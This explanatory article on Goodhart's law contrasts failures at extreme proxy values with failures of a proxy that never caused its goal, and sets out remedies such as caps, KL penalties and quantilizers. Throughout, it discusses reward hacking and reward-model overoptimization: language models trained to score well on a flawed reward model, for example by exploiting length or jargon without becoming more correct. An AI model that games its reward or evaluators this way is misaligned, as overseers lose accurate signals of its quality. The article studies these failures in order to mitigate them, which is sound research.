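# How the diagnosis of a proxy failure determines the remedy

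## What are the two ways a proxy can fail when it is pushed?

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of what they actually want. Schools raise test scores because learning is hard to measure. Developers train language models to score well with a reward model, a second model that predicts how humans would judge an answer. This works as long as the proxy and the goal rise and fall together, but they often stop doing so once people start to push the proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control.

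Goodhart's law covers failures with different causes. A proxy may track its goal over the ordinary range of values but stop tracking it at extreme ones. Or it may have no influence on the goal, and the two moved together only for some other reason. The difference should affect the choice of remedy. Pushing less hard seems sensible if the proxy works within limits, but it seems useless if the proxy never influenced the goal.

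### Levers, pushes and response curves

Call the goal G and the proxy M. A lever is any variable that someone can change and expects to move the goal, so a proxy becomes a lever as soon as someone acts on it instead of merely reading it. The push, u, is the distance by which an intervention moves the proxy from its ordinary value m₀. The response curve gives the expected change in the goal for each size of push:

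R(u) = E[G | someone sets M to m₀ + u] − E[G | nobody touches M]

The word "sets" matters because, among cases where M merely happens to equal m₀ + u, the goal may be well above average even though R(u) is zero. Selection means picking out naturally occurring cases with a high M, and manipulation means raising M directly. A basketball scout who signs tall players selects on height, while a coach who tries to make his existing players taller manipulates it.

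In regime breakdown the response curve climbs, reaches an edge, and then turns down. A simple version has a gain of b per unit of push up to an edge at a, and a loss of c per unit beyond it:

R(u) = b·u for u ≤ a, and R(u) = b·a − c·(u − a) for u > a

The best push is a, and the push does net harm once u exceeds a(1 + b/c). If the far slope is four times as steep as the near one, overshooting the edge by 25% wipes out the whole gain. Two more quantities therefore matter. The validated range covers the pushes for which someone has measured the effect on the goal itself. The margin is the distance deliberately left between the push used and the estimated edge.

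If the assumed causal link is mistaken, R(u) never rises. It is zero for every u, or it falls from the start because pushing does harm of its own. There is no limit to stay below, since no amount of pushing gives a better result than u = 0.

### Height and basketball

The running example is height and basketball ability. Readers worked much of it out in the discussion under Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), a post that sorts Goodhart failures by mechanism. Ability is the goal and height is the proxy, which correlates with ability and also directly helps. A treatment that made teenage players a few centimetres taller would probably improve most of them. But the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 2.72 metres (8′11″) because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. At some height below 2.72 metres, then, growing taller starts to reduce ability. Wadlow's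 case doesn't show what that height is, and few people are tall enough to help find it.

Suppose the coach hands out high-heeled shoes instead. Every player's measured height goes up, but nobody gains any skill, and the players run more slowly and hurt their feet. Lower heels would do less damage, but no heel height would improve the team.

The proxy is height in both stories, and height does help at basketball. Wearing heels is a mistake because they raise the measured height without changing the body. (Heels arguably add a little reach, so the example isn't perfectly clean.) Whether a proxy like height causes the goal therefore depends on how it is changed.

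Garrabrant gives a simpler example, in which the goal is height and the proxy is basketball skill. Someone who wants to be taller notices that tall people are good at basketball, so they start playing. However much practice improves their skill, it doesn't make them taller, because height affects skill but skill doesn't affect height.

### Garrabrant's four types and their remedies

Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms. *New paper* (2018), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research group, restates them with a basketball example for each. The last column gives the remedies from Garrabrant's original post.

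| Type | Why the proxy fails | In basketball | Garrabrant's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting on the proxy also selects for the noise in it | The best player is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably play worse | Take the highest proxy value anyway; look for a proxy that tracks the goal more tightly |
| Extremal | Cases with extreme proxy values differ from the ordinary cases in which people saw the correlation | Robert Wadlow | Choose a high value, but stay out of territory drastically different from where one learned the proxy |
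| Causal | The proxy correlates with the goal without causing it | Practising basketball to grow taller | Select on the proxy instead of changing it, or check that it causes the goal before intervening |
| Adversarial | Other agents arrange for high proxy values to serve their own ends | Aspiring professionals lie about their height | Keep the proxy secret, or make it very simple; Garrabrant thought success here very difficult |

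Extremal failure corresponds to regime breakdown, and causal failure to a mistaken causal link. Regressional failure is milder than either. The proxy overstates the result, but a higher proxy value still predicts a better one, so this diagnosis is no reason to push the proxy less.

A small mathematical example of Garrabrant's shows how extremal failure can follow a long run of success. The proxy and the goal are positively correlated normal variables, and every point outside a large circle around the origin is discarded. We draw k points and keep the one with the highest proxy value. At first, increasing k improves both the proxy and the goal, because they are correlated. As k grows without limit, the chosen point approaches the point on the circle where the proxy is highest, and there the goal is zero, which is its average. The boundary now determines the outcome, and the correlation no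 longer matters. Since this example involves only selection, extremal failure can occur even when nobody manipulates the proxy.

His remedy for it is to limit how far the proxy is pushed. He names regularization, which penalizes extreme solutions, and quantilization, which picks at random among the better options instead of taking the top one. His remedies for causal failure contain no such limit. One is to stop manipulating and only select. For instance, choosing between algorithms by their scores on test inputs doesn't change how any of them performs, so causal failure can't arise. The other is to find out, before intervening, whether the proxy causes the goal. A coach who follows this advice goes back to scouting or finds out what makes tall players good, instead of ordering lower heels.

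### A broader meaning of "causal"

The meaning of "causal Goodhart" has changed since the original post. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) apply the label to any case in which the regulator, their word for whoever acts on the metric, changes the relationship by intervening. In their example, a builder uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills. Even if the model is perfectly correct and the builder misunderstands nothing, enough windmills will slow the wind and invalidate the model.

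They sort such interventions by where the regulator acts:

- on a cause that the metric and the goal share, as when a teacher drills general test-taking skills and the scores on two tests then correlate less than before;
- on a link in the chain that leads from the goal to the metric;
- on the metric itself, as when a teacher simply alters the grades.

Altering the grades is the plainest example of a mistaken causal link. With the windmills, by contrast, the first one works as expected and the hundredth adds less, so the response curve climbs before it bends, much as in regime breakdown. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that moderate interventions can work better than extreme ones in causal cases. The shape of the response curve is therefore a better guide than the name of the category.

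They also file elsewhere a case that many people would call causal. Suppose a hidden variable X drives both quantities, so that the metric is X plus some noise and the goal is X plus other noise, and the regulator wrongly believes that the metric drives the goal. As long as the regulator only selects, Manheim and Garrabrant count any resulting failure as regressional or extremal. The arithmetic bears them out. If X varies as much as the metric's own noise does, a case that stands one point above average on the metric stands, on average, half a point above average on the goal. Selection collects that half point in spite of the false belief. Setting the metric by hand collects nothing. (Selection fails too if all the candidates have the same X, because then only noise separates them.)

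### Invariance as a matter of degree

The philosopher of science James Woodward's account of causal relationships puts both failures on one scale. *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) begins with the idea of an intervention, an idealized experiment on a variable X to learn its effect on Y. The intervention must change X, affect Y only through X, and be uncorrelated with other causes of Y. A relationship is invariant if it holds under at least some interventions on its variables. The set of changes under which it holds is its domain of invariance.

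High heels fail this test as an experiment on height because they slow the players directly. The added height contributes roughly nothing. This is why a mistaken link can produce either a flat curve or a falling one. The coach cares about the total effect, but diagnosing the failure requires separating the effect of the shoes from the effect of the height.

Woodward's example of a relationship with no invariance under intervention is the barometer. Falling air pressure causes storms and also lowers the reading, so the reading predicts storms. If someone turns the dial to a reading chosen by a random number generator and nails it in place, storms come and go as before and the correlation disappears. Even a slight turn of the dial has no effect on storms. In *Law and Explanation in Biology* (2001), Woodward generalizes that when two variables are effects of a common cause, their correlation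 breaks under any intervention on either of them. The correlation can still hold through many other changes, such as changes in the price of tea in China. A long record of stable correlation is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when the proxy is pushed.

The relationship between a car's gas pedal and its speed, an example Woodward takes from the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo, has a limited domain of invariance. Pressing the pedal changes the speed in a regular way until someone stamps on it hard enough to destroy the mechanism. The relationship also shifts with the slope of the road, the headwind and the fuel mixture, so a range validated on a flat, dry road may not carry over to a hill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* makes the same point with a spring, whose restoring force obeys Hooke's law, F = −kX, over some range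 of extensions X, beyond which the spring breaks. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a very wide range, but it too has a limit, where the effects of general relativity become important.

Woodward says in *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation* that invariance comes in degrees, while whether X causes Y at all seems to need a yes or a no. So there is a threshold for being causal, and relationships above it can be more or less invariant. A mistaken causal link is below the threshold because it has no range of invariance. Regime breakdown happens when a relationship above the threshold is pushed beyond the range over which it is invariant.

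The point at which a relationship stops holding depends partly on how one describes it, which complicates the choice of remedy. The ideal gas law breaks down when the molecules take up a large share of the volume or attract one another strongly. The van der Waals equation corrects for both and still holds in at least some of those conditions, so an engineer can either avoid the conditions or switch to the better equation. Manheim and Garrabrant make a similar distinction within the extremal type. In what they call model insufficiency, the true relationship is the same everywhere, but the proxy is based on too simple a model of it, such as a straight line fitted to a curve that looks straight in the data. A better model can help there. In a change of regime, the process itself differs beyond some point. The relation between altitude and wind speed, for example, changes above the atmospheric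 boundary layer, and even a perfect model of the lower region doesn't help in the upper one.

Their formula for a change of regime is G = M + x up to a threshold a, and G = M + y beyond it. If x and y are fixed numbers and y is smaller, the goal drops by x − y at the threshold and then climbs again, so a large enough push recovers the loss. The case for stopping therefore requires not just a threshold but also that the goal stay low beyond it, as it surely does for Wadlow.

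### The claim

The claim to test is that each diagnosis has its own remedy. If pushing the proxy moves the goal within some range, one should stop pushing some margin before the edge of that range. If pushing the proxy doesn't move the goal at all, one should repair or replace the proxy, because no amount of pushing will help. Manheim proposed something close to this in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018). He described regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimization that limited optimization and outside checks should be able to handle, but he thought causal failure was "less easily avoidable by being cautious".

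The claim is plausible given the two curves, but the curves are idealizations, and each half of the claim could fail in practice. A bound doesn't protect people if they can find the edge only by crossing it. The advice to give up on a non-causal proxy would be too strict if pushing one gently could sometimes do good in another way.

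## Why does a failure at extremes call for a bounded push, and how is the bound set?

In regime breakdown, the response curve rises to a peak and then falls, so someone who stops near the peak can keep using the proxy as it is. The diagnosis therefore calls for a limit and doesn't require a new proxy.

The proxy can't show where the goal peaks, because it keeps rising after the goal starts to fall. The limit has to be based on something else, such as measurements of the goal or an estimate of how much harm the ordinary, unoptimized options do.

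### Four ways to limit a push

The simplest limit is a cap, a maximum push set in advance. Doctors cap doses, and developers who steer a language model by adding a vector to its internal activations can cap the vector's length. A cap is easy to enforce, but choosing a good one requires knowing how large a push is safe.

Early stopping means raising the push in steps, measuring the goal after each step, and stopping when the goal no longer improves. This usually overshoots the peak by a step, because the decline has to be measured before it can be noticed. The overshoot is harmless if the push can be undone, as when developers restore a copy of a model saved before the decline. Patients can't always go back to an earlier dose.

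A third method puts a price on the push. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and researchers call this assignment its policy. Training against a reward model moves probability toward high-scoring answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy P has moved from a reference policy P₀, which is usually the model before this training:

D_KL(P‖P₀) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/P₀(x))

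We take the logarithm of the factor by which each answer's probability has changed, then average over the answers that the new policy gives. The result is zero if nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. For example, a policy that stops giving answers that held half of the reference policy's probability, and doubles the probability of every other answer, has moved by log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

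Developers then maximize the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence, where λ sets how heavily divergence is penalized. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the solution, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r(x)/λ), where r(x) is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. A large λ keeps the policy close to the reference, and as λ approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer.

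### Quantilizers and their bound

The fourth method is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed as a milder alternative to maximization. A quantilizer needs a trusted base distribution P₀ over options, meaning one where people would accept the average result of drawing from it. P₀ could be the range of things a competent employee might do, or the answers of a language model before any reward training. The quantilizer ranks the options by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the base probability, and draws from that fraction at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. With q = 1 it only imitates the base, and as q approaches zero it turns into a maximizer.

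Its appeal is a bound that takes two lines to derive. An option in the top fraction gets probability P₀(x)/q and every other option gets zero, so P(x) is never more than P₀(x)/q. Let c(x) be the true cost of option x, which may be unknown but is never negative. Then

E_P[c] = Σ P(x)·c(x) ≤ Σ (P₀(x)/q)·c(x) = (1/q) · E_P₀[c]

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If one option in a million from the base is a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes a disaster at most once in ten thousand draws on average. The derivation doesn't depend on the proxy, so the bound holds however bad the proxy is. The quantilizer's usefulness still depends on how well the proxy ranks the options.

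The bound applies to a single draw. A system that quantilizes separately at each of T steps can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by up to 1/q at every step, or (1/q)^T overall. With q = 0.5 and ten steps, that factor can reach 1,024. If the harm depends on the whole sequence, quantilizing over complete plans or answers is safer.

### A worked example with three outputs

Gans illustrates the methods in an appendix with a language model that can give three outputs to a prompt. Each output has a true acceptability, which is the goal, and a reward that mixes acceptability with a spurious feature.

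| Output | Base probability | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward looks like a good proxy, since its correlation with acceptability is about 0.88 under the base probabilities. The correlation is high because A beats B on both reward and acceptability, and C is rare. The base has an average acceptability of 0.743, while a reward maximizer always picks C, the least acceptable of the three, with an acceptability of 0.40.

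Gans gives only these two end points, but the values in between can be calculated from his numbers. Under a KL penalty, as λ decreases, acceptability rises to 0.82 at λ = 0.1 and peaks at about 0.86 near λ = 0.035. It then falls to 0.78 at λ = 0.01 and 0.55 at λ = 0.005, continuing toward 0.40. So three outputs and one slightly wrong reward are enough to produce a curve that rises and then falls.

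A quantilizer with q = 0.51 keeps all of C and all of A. Its average acceptability is (0.02 × 0.4 + 0.49 × 0.9)/0.51, or about 0.88. That is a little better than the average under the best KL penalty, because the quantilizer can't multiply any output's probability by more than 1/0.51, or about 2, while the best KL penalty multiplies the probability of C by 3.3.

In practice, nobody would know enough to choose exactly 0.51, but the choice doesn't have to be precise. With q = 0.1 the average is still 0.80, and every q between about 0.064 and 1 beats the base. Below 0.064 the quantilizer does worse than no optimization.

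The example also shows how loose the cost bound can be. If the cost is the shortfall from full acceptability, the base cost is 0.257 and the bound at q = 0.51 is 0.50, while the actual cost is 0.12. If the cost is instead the chance of getting C, the bound is 0.02/0.51, or 3.9%, and the quantilizer reaches it exactly. The bound is tight when the harmful options rank at the very top of the proxy, as they tend to in extremal failure.

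### A measured curve for reward models

Measuring such a curve for a real reward model takes a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which represented the goal. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 series language models against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

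One of the two optimization methods was best-of-n sampling, which samples n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence between the distribution of selected answers and the original model depends only on n. It is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

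With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In both curves, the α term represents the initial gain and the β term the growing damage. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of all sizes, while β shrank as the proxies got larger. A policy could therefore be optimized further against a larger reward model before the gold score began to fall.

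The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d* = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. Stopping at k times that distance keeps a share k(2 − k) = 1 − (1 − k)² of the gain, so the share lost is the square of the relative error in distance. Missing the peak distance by 20% loses 4% of the gain, missing it by half loses 25%, and going twice as far loses all of it.

The same calculation for the reinforcement-learning curve gives k(1 − log k). The table compares both with the kinked curve from the basketball example, which is four times as steep after the kink as before it.

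| Push, as a share of the best push | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning | Kinked curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 85% | 50% |
| 80% | 96% | 98% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 125% | 94% | 97% | 0% |
| 150% | 75% | 89% | −100% |
| 200% | 0% | 61% | −300% |

(The reinforcement-learning figures for short pushes are the least reliable, as Gao and colleagues doubt that their formula holds near zero.)

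On the smooth curves, stopping a little short of the peak loses little of the gain, because the curves are nearly flat there. It also takes far fewer samples. If best-of-n peaks at n = 1,000, stopping at 80% of the peak distance means drawing about 118 answers. Stopping at half the distance means drawing about 11, which would still give three quarters of the gain from a thousand. The whole gain is lost at twice the peak distance, but getting there would take about 50 billion samples, so it is unlikely to happen by accident.

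### How wide the margin should be

A margin that loses little performance isn't necessarily useful. The best-of-n curve is symmetrical around its peak, so stopping 20% late loses as much as stopping 20% early. If β is known and only the position of the peak is uncertain, the best policy is to aim at the average estimate of the peak, with no margin.

The kinked curve is different because stopping short of the edge and overshooting it do different amounts of harm per unit. One more unit of push gains b if the edge is still ahead and loses c if it is behind. The expected gain from another unit turns negative once the probability of having passed the edge exceeds b/(b + c). If c = 4b, the push should stop when that probability reaches 20%. If the edge is equally likely to be anywhere between 8 and 12, the push should stop at 8.8, which is 1.2 short of the edge's expected position of 10. The case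 for a margin therefore depends on how much steeper the curve is past the edge and how uncertain the edge's position is.

A bound is of little use if people can find the edge only by crossing it, but measurements from smaller pushes can sometimes predict where it is. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it with up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. A smooth curve starts to bend before its peak, so modest pushes can reveal roughly where the peak lies. The kinked curve is straight right up to the edge, so measurements from the safe side can't show where the edge is.

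They also found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that the limit depends mainly on the reward model and that a bound may carry over between policy sizes, though only two sizes were compared. A bound in nats doesn't carry over between methods, because reinforcement learning reaches the same improvement at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n.

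Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty. It made training settle at a shorter distance, but the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without it. The penalty also widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, though the researchers warned that this could depend on their training settings. On this evidence, a KL penalty is in effect a form of early stopping, and choosing λ is just as hard as choosing a stopping point.

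"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the decline in the gold score mainly to extremal failure. If the proxy were simply the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy, and it didn't. The paper gives the example of a reward model that learns to favour length because longer answers are always better in its training data, even though beyond some length further text adds nothing. This explanation is reasonable, but it was inferred from the shape of the curve, and the mechanism wasn't tested. The gold score also came from a reward model, so the experiment leaves out any gap between human labels and what people really want. And α and β describe GPT-3-era models, so anyone working with a newer one would have to fit them again.

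Instead of stopping early, developers can extend the range in which the reward model is reliable by collecting new human judgements on the partly trained model's current answers, training a new reward model on them, and continuing from there. If the gold score follows the same curve from its start in each round, splitting a distance d into k rounds adds β·d·log k to the final gold score. Gao and colleagues derived this formula from their fitted curve and expected it to fail once the rounds become very short.

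More recent work tries to make the limit depend on the case. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several value estimators in parallel and reduces the weight of a reward wherever their estimates differ or the human ratings vary widely. The agent can then push hard where the reward seems reliable and gently elsewhere. In small grid worlds and simulated robot tasks with simulated annotators, Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking (behaviour that scores well without serving the goal). The method assumes that the reward is least accurate where the estimates or ratings vary most. It would not discount an error shared by all the estimators and annotators, and reward models trained on the same data may well share errors.

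### When extreme errors are too common

All of these methods work less well, and one can fail outright, if the proxy sometimes errs by an enormous amount. We can write the proxy as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ. A distribution has a light tail if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, as in the normal distribution, and a heavy tail if they become rare more slowly, as in a power law.

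In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) calculated how the goal changes as one selects an ever smaller top fraction by the proxy, with errors that are independent of the goal. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the goal keeps rising. If the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the goal rises to a plateau. If the error follows a power law instead, the goal rises and then falls back to the average one would get without selecting, because the top-scoring options are then the ones with the largest errors.

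They also offer a rough limit for heavy-tailed errors. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal in the whole population, selecting a fraction smaller than √(ρ⁻² − 1) can be counterproductive. This limit is roughly the top half for ρ = 0.9 and the top 14% for ρ = 0.99. Selecting the top 1% would require ρ = 0.99995. The limits are far looser for normal errors. At ρ = 0.99, the proxy remains informative until one selects about 2 options in 100 billion.

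The rule is only a guide. In one of the paper's cases, where the goal also has a power-law tail, the harm starts only when one selects fewer than about one option in four million. Still, one can infer very little about how hard it is safe to push from a correlation of 0.9, even though most people would consider it excellent.

Heavy tails are especially bad for the KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. When the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward and the goal is light-tailed, these policies do no better on the goal than the reference policy.

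The construction slightly raises the probability of extremely high-scoring answers. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is t⁻³, so the chance of a reward above a million is 1 in 10¹⁸. A new policy gives such answers once in 100,000 times and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average reward by at least 10. The KL divergence is about 10⁻⁵ × log(10¹³), or 0.0003 nats, so no practical penalty would prevent the change. If the chance of a reward above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same change would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

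The KL divergence barely reflects this change because it averages the logarithms of the probability ratios, so a huge ratio on a rare answer adds little. In the example the ratio is 10¹³. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 limits every ratio to 100, however heavy the tails are. Chi-squared regularization, which penalizes the squares of these ratios, lies between the two. The quantilizer's cost bound therefore holds even with heavy tails, but its benefit may disappear. Kwa and colleagues also studied random choice among all options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, which amounts to quantilizing. If the errors are independent of the goal and their tail is heavy enough compared with the goal's, the expected goal value returns to its ordinary average as the threshold rises.

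Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The rewards for ordinary generated text looked approximately normally distributed. They also searched directly for token sequences that the larger model overrates. If a policy produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. This is encouraging for KL penalties, but no search can cover every possible sequence, and a reward taken from sales or profits could easily have heavier tails than a trained reward model.

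When the tail is the problem, a developer can also clip the reward so no answer scores above a fixed maximum. Researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. But if the goal itself has a heavy tail, clipping creates a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent trained on clipped profits can receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

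### Errors that depend on the goal

Light tails should have prevented the decline that Gao and colleagues measured if the errors were independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues prove that under those conditions, weakening the KL penalty raises a goal that has no upper limit without limit. They favor the explanation that the errors in Gao's experiment weren't independent. Answers that exploit a flaw in the reward model may be worse because they exploit it.

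One of their examples shows how much this matters. The goal is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When the goal is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4; otherwise the error is zero. The proxy is right on average at every level of the goal, and neither the goal nor the error has a heavy tail. Yet an extreme proxy score almost always comes from a mediocre option with a large error, and in the limit the expected goal returns to zero.

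*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption in two further cases. If the goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising under selection whatever their correlation. In the other case, the errors follow a power law and large errors occur with low values of the goal. The goal then falls to its minimum as selection gets stricter, and falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, contrary to the simple rule that lighter tails are safer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case, in which the proxy is again right on average at every level of the goal, but the expected goal falls without limit.

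So testing a proxy for heavy tails isn't enough to set a bound. One also has to know whether the options the proxy overrates most are worse than average, and the only way to find out is to measure how well high-scoring options meet the goal.

### Estimating the base cost

The quantilizer's bound avoids these questions about errors, but it needs an estimate of the base cost. If τ is the highest expected cost that people will accept, q must be at least the base cost divided by τ. For rare disasters, the base cost is hard to estimate. If n independent draws from the base contain no disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 0.1% after 3,000 draws. Someone who accepts a 1% risk of disaster can then set q to 0.1, but someone who accepts only 0.1% has to set q to 1 and can't optimize at all.

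Using q = 0.01 at that stricter standard would require about 300,000 clean draws, each judged against the goal itself rather than the proxy. The draws must also come from the conditions in which the system will run, because a base distribution that was safe in testing may be less safe elsewhere.

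## Why does no amount of pushing help when the causal link is mistaken, and what does?

A cap, an early stop or a KL penalty preserves a gain that moderately optimizing the proxy has already produced. If the proxy doesn't influence the goal, no amount of optimization produces a gain for these limits to preserve.

### The zero-slope argument

Suppose the goal changes by β for each unit of push, and pushing also has a cost that grows with the square of the push:

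R(u) = βu − ½ku²

The constant k sets how fast the loss grows. The curve peaks at u = β/k, where the gain is β²/(2k). If β is zero, the peak is at u = 0 and a push of size u loses ½ku². Halving the push cuts the loss to a quarter, but no push produces a gain. The best cap is therefore zero, and the best KL penalty is so heavy that the policy doesn't move.

The formula also gives the loss from this mistake. Someone who believes the slope is b pushes to b/k and expects to gain b²/2k. If the slope is really zero, they lose that amount. Misjudging the size of a real effect does much less harm. Someone who overestimates a positive slope by a quarter still keeps 94% of the available gain.

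The squared cost is only a convenience. With β = 0, any cost that starts at zero and never becomes negative gives the same answer.

### Useless pushes and harmful pushes

If the slope and the cost are both zero, the response curve is flat, and pushing is useless but harmless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. Their version concerns noise in a measure used for selection and involves no causal graph, but the terms are useful here too.

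A mistaken link does harm only if the push has some other effect. The push may cost money, carry a risk, or have a side effect, such as high heels slowing the players down. It may also displace effort. If each hour of real teaching raises learning by γ, a teacher who spends h hours raising scores by other means lowers learning by γh, even if those means are harmless in themselves.

Uselessness and harm need different repairs. Removing a harmful side effect stops the damage but doesn't produce a gain.

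### Three causal graphs

A proxy can predict a goal without influencing it because a third variable drives both, or because the goal drives the proxy. Someone can also overwrite the proxy directly, whatever its usual relation to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant draw a causal graph for each kind of intervention and shade the variable that the regulator changes. In all three graphs, pushing the proxy leaves the goal unchanged, so measuring that response doesn't reveal which other variable would move the goal, and one needs to know the causal graph to find it.

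In the earlier case of **a common cause**, the proxy and the goal each consist of a hidden variable X plus separate noise. Setting the proxy by hand does nothing for the goal, but raising X by one unit raises both by one unit, so the regulator should look for a way to raise X. If the regulator sets X to the same high value everywhere, the goal improves, but the proxy no longer predicts it. HDL cholesterol, which is higher in people who have fewer heart attacks, may be a medical example of such a proxy.

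Gao and colleagues point out that a reward model's preference for length can also rest on a mistaken causal link. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, selecting for length may produce longer answers that are no better. They expected this to look like regressional failure in their experiments, so a common cause of length and quality would not explain the decline they measured.

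**The goal causes the proxy.** Learning affects what pupils write in an exam, which determines their score. Handing out the answers beforehand raises scores without changing learning. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, setting the middle variable directly (here, what pupils write) makes the goal and the metric independent. The score is a good measure of learning as long as nobody interferes with this chain, so the remedy is to leave the chain alone and look for something that causes learning.

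The direct manipulation graph describes the teacher who alters the grades. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a version for artificial agents. The agent can act on a variable that predicts an outcome it cares about when the variable is left undisturbed, but doesn't reliably cause that outcome. An agent that has learned only the correlation may use its actions to change that variable and do worse. To avoid this, it needs a causal model that separates the effects of its own actions from changes that come from elsewhere.

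Models that learn from data can have the same problem as agents that act on the world. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi argue in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that a model can end up optimizing a misaligned proxy if it learns from data without taking their causal structure into account. They make this argument for three causal structures, including the common cause.

### A legal model trained to sound like a lawyer

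Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a language model on a proxy that ignored whether its answers were correct. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, and yes-or-no questions from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a legal reasoning benchmark that includes a task about hearsay. They instructed the model to end each response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

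The proxy was a weighted sum of three features: number of citations (weight 1.0), number of legal jargon terms (0.7) and length in words (0.3). Sahoo and Shenk measured each feature in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and clipped it at three. They trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which generates a group of responses to each question, here eight, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They also recorded whether each response was correct but did not use this in training.

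Over the 476 training steps the proxy rose from about −0.5 to +1.7. On 320 questions that the model hadn't trained on, the results were:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, counting a missing answer as wrong | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share of responses with a yes or no | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy when there was a yes or no | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per response | 0.056 | 0.609 |
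| Jargon terms per response | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

All 16 tasks got worse, and accuracy on nine of them fell to zero. Most of the responses simply no longer contained an answer.

Whether this counts as useless or harmful depends on how one scores a missing answer. During training, Sahoo and Shenk logged a "true reward" of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. It stayed near zero throughout. Scoring the table the same way gives 0.10 before training (50% right minus 40% wrong) and 0.03 after (7% minus 4%). By that measure the training did little damage, because most of the wrong answers disappeared along with the right ones, but the trained model would have been almost worthless to someone who needed an answer.

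The experiment is also an extreme case of a mistaken link. Citations and legal vocabulary presumably correlate with quality in documents that lawyers write, but they did not in the model's own responses, even before training. Sahoo and Shenk computed an index of lawyerly style, which depended mostly on length, and the untrained model's responses that scored higher on it were slightly less likely to be correct.

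### Whether a smaller push would have helped

If the failure were regime breakdown, accuracy should have risen before it fell. Sahoo and Shenk tested three early checkpoints on a separate set of 84 questions:

| Training step | KL divergence | Proxy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

The checkpoints show only a decline. The first value equals the untrained model's accuracy on the larger set, and it had fallen by a third within the first tenth of training. Sahoo and Shenk liken the pattern to the curve that Gao and colleagues measured, but that curve rises before it falls.

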